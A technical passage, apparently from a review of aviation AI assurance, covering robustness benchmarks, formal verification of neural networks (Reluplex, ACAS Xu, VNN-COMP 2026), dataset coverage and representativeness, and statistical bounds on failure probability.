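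A benchmark of this kind addresses much of the objection about norm balls, since its simulated fog resembles real fog, but the other objections remain. The average gives fog the same weight as compression errors regardless of the local climate, and a comparison with AlexNet means nothing in a hazard assessment. The software also overlays the fog pattern on the photograph without accounting for each object's distance, and the 15 corruptions do not include rain or sun glare.

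The method is more useful than the published scores. An applicant could build a similar set for runway images, choose the severities from the ODD, and weight each condition by how often aircraft encounter it. The resulting score would be much closer to an estimated failure rate, though its accuracy would still be limited by how realistic the simulated weather is. EASA's objective on adverse conditions seems to call for roughly this kind of test.

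### Whether adversarial training helps in fog

If training a model against attacks also protected it against weather and noise, an adversarial score might serve as a shortcut. Vidot and colleagues saw some support for this idea in experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, who reported that improving adversarial robustness also improved robustness to corruptions.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These models did better than ordinary models on noise and many kinds of blur, but worse on fog and contrast. On the most severe change of contrast, the ordinary model was 85.66% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.29%.

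Their explanation is that noise mostly disturbs fine detail, and adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on that detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. Fog and lower contrast disturb those broad patterns. A runway detector trained this way might therefore become safer with a noisy sensor but more dangerous in fog, even as its benchmark score rose.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training with a suitably chosen budget improved accuracy on common corruptions and was a strong baseline. But a developer has to tune the training to get this benefit, and accuracy can fall in one condition even when the average improves.

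Robustness transfers even less well to new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks and simulated weather, often brought little or no robustness to the differences between real image collections. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. These results also limit what an applicant can claim from a corruption benchmark and are a good reason to collect real images in fog.

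Vidot and colleagues' remark therefore holds for noise but not for fog, one of the two weather conditions that EASA names. An applicant would need separate evidence for each condition.

### Proofs over brightness and rotation

Another response is to prove robustness to a physical change, such as a uniform increase in brightness, instead of to every change in a norm ball. The brightness increase has one unknown, its size, whereas an arbitrary change to the image has 196,608. If the developer considers only whole steps from 0 to 26 levels, each image has 27 versions. Running the detector on all 27 is a complete check for that image and that change, and it doesn't require a verification tool.

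Rotation is harder because the angle varies continuously and each pixel of the rotated image blends several original ones. It matters for aircraft because a forward-facing camera's view rotates when the aircraft banks. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) calculates upper and lower limits for every pixel over a range of angles, then verifies the network for all images within those limits.

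*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing to such changes. For brightness, it randomises the amount of the change. This does not work for rotation because of the blended pixels, so the method instead adds noise to the image, samples many closely spaced angles, and bounds how much the image can differ between one sampled angle and the next. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4%. This is an impressive research result, because the changes covered are far larger in ℓ∞ terms than a budget of 8/255. However, about 70% of the images still lack a correct and certified answer, and as with other smoothing methods, each certificate holds only with high probability.

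For an applicant, the main benefit of these methods is that they make the claim readable. "The runway position stays within tolerance for bank angles up to 10 degrees" could appear in a requirement, and a test pilot could comment on it. But the proof is still local to each image and covers only the changes that the developer listed. Rain at dusk with a dirty lens combines several changes, and an exhaustive check needs more computation with each added parameter. With four parameters of 27 steps each, every image would have more than half a million versions.

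### Where the scores are useful

Adversarial attacks are good at finding defects. EASA wants applicants to include adversarial test cases, which it describes as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. It suggests finding such inputs with optimisation tools and then retraining the model on them. A single failure can reveal that the detector relies on the grass beside the runway, but the number of failures found this way does not measure safety.

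Robustness scores can also help a developer choose between two candidate models, as long as both are tested with the same attack, budget and images. Given the results on fog, the comparison should include corrupted images too.

A proof of stability can be more direct evidence of compliance. If the sensor specification supports an input limit and the system engineers have set an output tolerance, a proof that the output stays within that tolerance for all inputs within the limit is evidence for EASA's stability objective at the images it covers. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations in current research. It also wants applicants to verify stability and robustness again after they convert the trained model for the aircraft's computer, so a score from the research workstation is not enough.

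The worst case is the natural measure for deliberate attack, because an adversary does not choose changes at random. Such an attack can also work through the sensor. Vidot and colleagues cite experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial images still fooled a classifier that received them through a camera. But someone who paints a false marking on a taxiway can change a small area completely and need not stay within 8 levels. The budget for that attacker would have to describe how much paint he can apply and where.

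## Formal verification of neural networks

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. Testing cannot do this when the region contains too many inputs to try. The user supplies the trained network, the region, and a condition that the output must satisfy. For adversarial robustness, the region is the norm ball around a test image, and the condition is that the predicted class does not change. Verifiers can also check other properties, such as "if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn".

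Most verifiers search for an input in the region that breaks the condition. There are three possible results:

- the verifier proves that no such input exists;
- it finds one and returns it as a counterexample;
- it gives up or runs out of time, and the question stays open.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network once, but a proof is much harder to check, so the user normally has to trust the verification tool.

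Vidot and colleagues name soundness and completeness as the important criteria for a verifier. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one can prove every true property, given enough time. Soundness matters more for certification because an unsound tool can supply false evidence, while an incomplete one may leave an applicant without evidence.

### Interval propagation by hand

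A small made-up network shows how a sound method can fail to prove something true. It has two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Its two hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

The output is *h*₂ − *h*₁, and the user wants a proof that it always stays above 0.3. Interval propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

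1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so *h*₁ lies in [0, 0.4].
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.6 and at most 1.0, so *h*₂ lies in [0.6, 1.0].
3. *h*₂ − *h*₁ is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

The lower limit of 0.2 is too low to prove the property. But neither ReLU receives a negative number here, so the output is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies in [0.4, 0.8]. The property therefore holds with a margin. Step 3 fails to prove it because it combines the smallest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.6, and no single input can have both values.

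### Tighter bounds

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In the example, it cancels *x*₁ and arrives at 2*x*₂, which proves the property. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula fits, so the tool encloses the function between two straight lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) lies between the lines 0 and (*z* + 1)/2. At *z* = 0 the upper line gives 0.5, although the true value is 0, and gaps like this can build up from layer to layer. LiRPA is a framework that unifies these methods. To prove robustness with it, the user has to show that the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

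Abstract interpretation is a more general approach borrowed from program analysis. The tool encloses the set of inputs in a simple shape and computes how each layer transforms it, enlarging the shape where necessary so that it still contains every true value. The simplest shape is an interval box. Zonotopes, which can record how values depend on each other, usually give tighter results but need more computation. AI², an early verifier of this kind, is sound but incomplete, so it either proves a property or returns an inconclusive result. Its developers ran it on networks with more than 238,000 parameters.

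A tool can also split the region and bound each piece separately. If it cuts the range of *x*₁ in half, interval propagation gives a lower limit of exactly 0.3 for both halves, but the proof needs a limit above 0.3. Cutting the range into quarters raises the limit to 0.35, and the proof succeeds. Splitting *x*₂ never helps, however finely, because the piece with the smallest *x*₂ still has a limit of 0.2. A tool that splits the wrong input can therefore use up all its time without finding a proof.

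### Complete methods and their cost

Branch and bound turns splitting into a complete method. The tool computes bounds for a region of inputs, splits the region if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats this for every undecided piece. It can also split on a ReLU instead of the region, treating positive and negative inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. Once the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network is linear and a solver can settle the question exactly.

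Mixed-integer programming represents the same choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a general optimiser for the search. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over the cases with a solver for the arithmetic. In the worst case, all these methods have 2ⁿ combinations to search for *n* ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Like an incomplete verifier, a complete one may return no answer if it has a time limit.

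Reluplex reduces the number of cases by delaying the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by allowing a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent during the search for a solution. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle all the others. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses the same principles but accepts more kinds of network and can divide a problem into parts.

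### Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is near. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table they were meant to replace. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

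They used Reluplex to check ten properties. The table describes six of them.

| Property | Result | Total time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (lower scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
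| 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

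Vidot and colleagues summarise the experiment as ten properties, with two timeouts and run times from under 8 minutes to almost 5 days. The longest time is misleading because it is the total for property 1 on 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours per network. The longest time Katz and colleagues list for a single network is about 50 hours, for property 6. Property 4 was much faster, averaging about 5 minutes per network.

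The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had written a property stricter than the behaviour they wanted. A verifier can expose such a mismatch, but someone who understands the aircraft has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

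These networks have since become easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The winning tool needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since all three tools used graphics processors.

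### What the 2026 competition measured

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. They award 10 points for a correct answer, deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and give nothing for a timeout. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems.

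α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of them involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. The table shows its results on some of the other benchmarks.

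| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
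| Image classifiers on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These results confirm that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but left more than a third of those for the small transformers unsolved, even though the transformers had a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Their clean accuracy was about 60%. The designers deliberately made this benchmark hard by removing images on which an attack succeeded or a basic method could easily produce a proof, so the results give little indication of how often the tool would succeed on ordinary images.

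A benchmark from Collins Aerospace is closer to what an applicant might need. Its networks use sensor readings over time to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some properties require that small changes in the readings change the estimate only slightly. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to stay within an expected range for given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, so verification is already practical for networks of this size and type.

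Finding a counterexample is often fairly easy, but proving that none exists usually takes more elaborate methods. SuperSimple, a simple baseline tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, can need a lot of time. A benchmark designer ran it on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the properties timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. The better of the two CIFAR-10 networks at the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 57.19%.

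### DLV and its 138 million parameters

Vidot and colleagues describe DLV as scalable, sound and complete. The tool predates Reluplex, and the largest network it was tested on had more than 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. This makes it sound as though complete verification of large image classifiers was already possible.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents DLV, whose results apply only to the region and the manipulations (such as scratches or changes in lighting) that the user chooses. DLV searches the region in discrete steps, layer by layer. The search is complete only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between the beginning and the end of a step. Manipulations are minimal for discretised images, in which each value is a whole number of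 brightness levels. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work showed that a Lipschitz constant can also guarantee minimality.

Huang and colleagues call an exhaustive search in unit steps impractical. A standard input to VGG16, for example, has 150,528 values. If each value may rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, a number with more than 71,000 digits. If the user lets only ten values change, there are 59,049 images, which a computer can check. The resulting guarantee covers only those images, which are a tiny fraction of the norm ball.

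Reluplex, by contrast, covers every real-valued input in the region it checks. An assessor who sees a tool described as "complete" would therefore need to ask which inputs are covered.

### What a proof could replace

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the avionics standard DO-178C, allows an applicant to meet some verification objectives by formal analysis instead of testing. The applicant must justify that the method is sound and state its assumptions. Vidot and colleagues base their hopes for formal methods on this precedent.

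If an applicant wants formal analysis to replace structural coverage, DO-333 requires them to show that the set of requirements is complete, in addition to providing individual proofs. This is very hard for perception, where, as Huang and colleagues concede, the ideal is to match human judgement. Ten properties do not fully specify ACAS Xu either, but engineers can write more because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

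The taxiing benchmark in the table is an attempt to give an image-based controller inputs of this kind. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the verifier works with four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings. A property can then refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and someone would have to show that these represent what the camera will see. Proofs about camera movement can also be extremely narrow. In another benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

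Most of these proofs also concern a single output of the network, while an accident usually develops over many outputs. A network may give advisories that are each sensible but that together steer two aircraft into each other over the course of a minute. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al.) describes a separate competition for this problem, in which tools analyse a network together with the system it controls.

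### Rounding and mistakes in the verifier

Rounding can undermine these proofs, as it can Lipschitz certificates. Even the order of additions can matter, since in standard double precision (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A proof with a very thin margin might therefore not hold on the computer that runs the network, and changes made in deployment can add further differences.

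Rounding errors can also occur in the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been much slower, and they regularly checked the accumulated error. They state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. So although the Reluplex algorithm is sound, the program that produced the ACAS Xu results lacks that guarantee. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

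Ordinary programming mistakes are a further risk. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, had the most, with 955. Its developer partly blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples to test for soundness. These figures do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because a user can detect them by running the network.

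The competition can also miss false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers reject a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for the winner. ACT did much worse than the winner on CIFAR-100 and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The 200 proofs may still be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because they had removed most images with known counterexamples.

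An aviation applicant would have to address this through tool qualification, showing that the tool is reliable enough for its purpose. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks the tool's output. The companion standard DO-330 defines five levels, the strictest of which apply to tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier can only miss an error, so it would normally need one of the two least demanding levels. Its developer would still have to define what the tool must do and show that it does so.

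Research tools change quickly and rarely come with such evidence. Vibecheck is an extreme example. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it came second in 2026 with no recorded incorrect results. An assessor would probably still want to know who had reviewed the code.

The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. An applicant could then qualify a small proof checker instead of a large and changing verifier. Researchers have begun to build tools that produce such proofs, but the 2026 competition did not yet require proofs in this form.

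## Training data, test data and the probability of failure

Testers and verifiers use a written requirement to decide what to check. When nobody can write the requirement down, as with "find the runway", examples have to partly fill its role. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" fixes that, but someone then has to define "person", and no such definition describes a person in terms of pixels. In practice, the labelled images determine what counts as a pedestrian, so Delseny and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the system's specification.

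Someone therefore has to check that the data are correct, complete and consistent, as reviewers do with written requirements. A mislabelled image acts like a wrong requirement, and a lack of images of wheelchair users acts like a missing one. The data can also contain rules that nobody intended, such as the link between runways and grass in the earlier example.

### Dividing the operational design domain into boxes

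Developers start by describing the operational design domain (ODD) with parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes deriving the component's ODD from a description of where and how operators will use the whole system. EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals to check whether a dataset is complete. This cuts the domain into boxes, and developers can count the data points in each box.

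In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near.

| Parameter | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
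| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 |

Even these five parameters produce 55,296,000 boxes. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advisory and assuming that the other aircraft flies level, as it did in their simulations. They then removed encounters that cannot end in a conflict. With 10 seconds left, for example, an aircraft climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of about 533 feet. Two aircraft count as nearly colliding within 100 feet, so only relative altitudes up to about 633 feet matter at that point. After they also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, 76,416 boxes remained.

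The existing dataset's 1.97 million rows fell in only 2,001 of these boxes, or 2.62%, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the operational design domain. The method gives developers a list of empty boxes that they can turn into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues believe that their reductions preserve every safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful for the previous advisory. The similar ACAS Xu networks tend to repeat their last advisory, so a network might handle the same encounter well after "clear of conflict" and badly after "descend". The reductions also leave out aircraft that are moving apart, so nobody checks whether the network might send one back towards the other.

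A box counts as covered once it contains a single data point. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that someone has tried that region, not that the model behaves correctly there. For images, EASA also considers it impossible to list every possible background. A dataset for a runway detector could fill every box for distance, visibility and time of day without including a runway beside a lake.

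### Checking the proportions

A dataset can cover the whole ODD and still contain the wrong proportions of each condition. To check representativeness, EASA expects applicants to use statistical tests such as the chi-squared test, which compares the number of data points *O* in each interval with the number *E* that the intended distribution predicts:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*.

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the same DLR group (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues) found this χ² test unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose half the approaches in a dataset should take place at night and the actual share is 50.2%. With 1,000 approaches, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two categories. With a million approaches, it is 16, so the dataset fails even though the difference has no practical effect on safety.

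The group therefore used Cramér's V, which is √(χ²/*n*) for *n* data points and comes to 0.004 in both cases. It also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the intended share of an interval and *Q* the actual share. The divergence grows quickly when an interval that should contain data has almost none.

The two measures can disagree. In the VerticalCAS data, relative altitude had a V of 0.17, which is "good" on the group's scale, and a KL divergence of 1.04, which is a "fail". The data filled about 90% of the altitude intervals but clustered within 500 feet of zero, while the intended distribution was much wider. EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, and the group adapted its own from statistical conventions. An applicant free to choose the measure could therefore influence the verdict. The group's proposed rule prevents this by requiring data in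 every interval and an acceptable result on both measures.

A more serious weakness is that the intended distribution itself relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions, because the group had no operational data for this demonstration. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The group also checked each parameter separately, so a dataset could pass with the right share of approaches in snow and the right share at night, but none in snow at night.

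Delseny and colleagues think that, for images, developers can detect some unrepresentative datasets but cannot guarantee in advance that a dataset is representative. Their working group disagreed about whether to require only the test set to be representative. This would make training data easier to collect, but developers might discover problems with that data very late.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting the data

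Developers can introduce mistakes whenever they collect, clean, label or convert the data. EASA's examples include using different cameras in development and in service, taking all the data from one source, and labelling images incorrectly. Someone cleaning the data may also delete a rare but genuine event as an outlier. EASA wants applicants to be able to trace every dataset to its source and repeat each operation on it.

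Vidot and colleagues list six attributes of data quality. The last column of the table draws partly on the measures that Delseny and colleagues describe.

| Attribute | Meaning | Can developers measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The recorded values are right | Partly. They can measure the same thing in another way, but the true value may be unknown |
| Consistency | Preprocessing has not damaged the data | Yes, by comparing values and formats before and after |
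| Relevance | There are enough data, with the right information for the task | Partly. They can count the data but must judge whether the content is suitable |
| Timeliness | The data are available when needed | Yes, as the delay between collection and use |
| Traceability | The source is reliable and transmission has not altered the data | Mostly, by checking records of the source and each operation |
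| Fairness | The data are free of undesirable bias | Only for biases that someone thinks to look for |

The test set needs particular care because it supplies the evidence about the finished model. For safety-related applications, EASA wants it to share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is a weak condition for video, since successive frames count as different data points even when they are almost identical. Keeping all the frames from a flight in the same set would be safer.

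EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that replace an existing high-fidelity model, since that model can generate the whole test set. EASA also warns that developers may need a new test set if they see a poor result and go back to change the data or the training.

### Bounds from the training data

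Vidot and colleagues give two general forms of generalisation bound, where *r* is a model's true error on all the inputs it may meet and *r̂* its measured error on *n* training examples. The first comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning:

Pr( |*r* − *r̂*| ≤ ε(complexity, *n*, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the size of the permitted gap, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The gap shrinks with more data and grows with the model's complexity.

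One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. EASA prints a bound based on it:

gap < √( (*d* log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *n* ),

where *d* is the VC dimension. If *d* is 100,000 and developers train on a million images, the formula limits the gap only to about 55 percentage points at 95% confidence. Delseny and colleagues estimate that a gap of 10⁻⁵ for such a model would require around 10¹⁵ examples. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data.

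The PAC-Bayesian form measures complexity differently:

Pr( *r* ≤ *r̂* + ε(KL(*Q*‖*P*), *n*, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Before training, developers give each model in a collection a weight. These weights define the distribution *P*, and training changes them to *Q*. The KL divergence between *P* and *Q* is small if the weights have changed little, so the bound depends on how much the training data changed the weights, not on everything the models could have learned. Vidot and colleagues note that this approach is known for tight bounds. But *r* is the error of the weighted collection, so a developer who installs one network from it cannot simply apply the guarantee to that network. MLEAP's results with generalisation bounds were inconclusive for deep networks.

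### What a test set can establish

EASA notes that applicants can avoid the problem of model complexity by calculating a bound from test data instead. For a model fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( |*r* − *r̂*| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²),

where *r̂* is now the error on *n* independent test images. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a gap of

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*) ).

With 10,000 images, this is about 0.0136. If the detector gets 2% of the images wrong, its true error is therefore at most about 3.4% at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It assumes that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, so it no longer applies if the airline opens a route to a foggier airport.

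This precision is useful for comparing two detectors but far too coarse for most safety targets. Halving the gap takes four times as many images, and a gap of 10⁻⁵ would take about 18 billion.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when errors are very rare, and a test without failures supports a much tighter limit. If the probability of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. To support a limit of 10⁻⁵, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

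The usual target for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

Video can make these numbers look easier to reach than they are, because frames from one landing in the same weather are far from independent trials. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300,000 frames in under three hours, but they may show only a few approaches.

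Developers also have to convert errors per image into failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a recognition system that misses one obstacle in 1,000. If a car meets one obstacle per minute in a city, the system fails 0.06 times per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle per hour, the same system fails 0.001 times per hour.

### From wrong frames to system failures

The dependence between frames also affects the probability that a system fails. Suppose a runway detector processes 600 frames during an approach and has a 0.1% chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector gets either every frame right or every frame wrong, the chance is 0.1%.

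Correlation does not necessarily make the system safer. An error on one frame in 600 is easy to filter out, but errors on 600 frames in a row could mislead the aircraft throughout the approach. Real video falls between these extremes. Successive frames look much alike, and a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image.

Pai examines these problems using the aircraft emergency-braking system mentioned earlier, which warns a taxiing crew about "No Entry" signs. He argues that it makes sense to give a learned model a probability of failure, even if the model is frozen, because the inputs it meets vary at random. Conventional practice gives software no such probability. For a yes-or-no classifier, he shows that the true error *r* equals the probability of failure per input.

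The safety assessment classes a faulty warning as a minor failure condition because the crew already watches for signs. Such a condition may occur at most once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues allotted part of this allowance to missed signs, at 4 in 10,000 flights. Dividing that by the average of two signs per flight gives Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

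The number of images available depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots. At that speed, it travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. This leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the system must process its 12 images.

Since confirmation takes six detections, the system fails after seven or more misses. If each image has an independent miss probability *p*, the probability of failure is

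Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The choice of formula affects the estimated probability of failure. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson approximation, required five detections and allowed misses in up to 19% of images. For those settings, Pai's formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

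Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that the test requires 26,393 independent image samples. The calculation assumes a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and a 0.1% chance that the bound fails.

Correlation between images could still undermine the result. A network that misses all 12 images of 10% of signs, and no images of the rest, meets the per-image requirement exactly. But the system then misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai uses independence only to set the requirements and calls on developers to verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. For this system, they could also test the top-level target directly. If the system confirmed the sign in all of about 15,000 independent encounters, that would support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, whatever the correlation between frames.

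Such a test is expensive but feasible because the failure condition is only minor. Pai also finds that research on cars links the performance of pedestrian detectors to safety arguments but does not show how to derive the required values from the safety targets. His own method is a clear advance in this respect, but he has not yet extended it to models that return a position, such as runway detectors.

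### Redundancy and simulation

Developers can use several models when testing a single one would take too many trials. Suppose an aircraft has three runway detectors, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per approach, and the system fails only if all three do. If their failures are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹. Developers could then support each detector's figure with 3,000 failure-free approaches, instead of testing the whole system on 3 billion.

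This reduction in testing is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If one in 100 of a detector's failures has a cause that makes all three fail, such as dense fog, the combined probability of failure is at least 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the target. Developers would again need to test about 3 billion approaches to show that such shared failures occur less than once in a billion.

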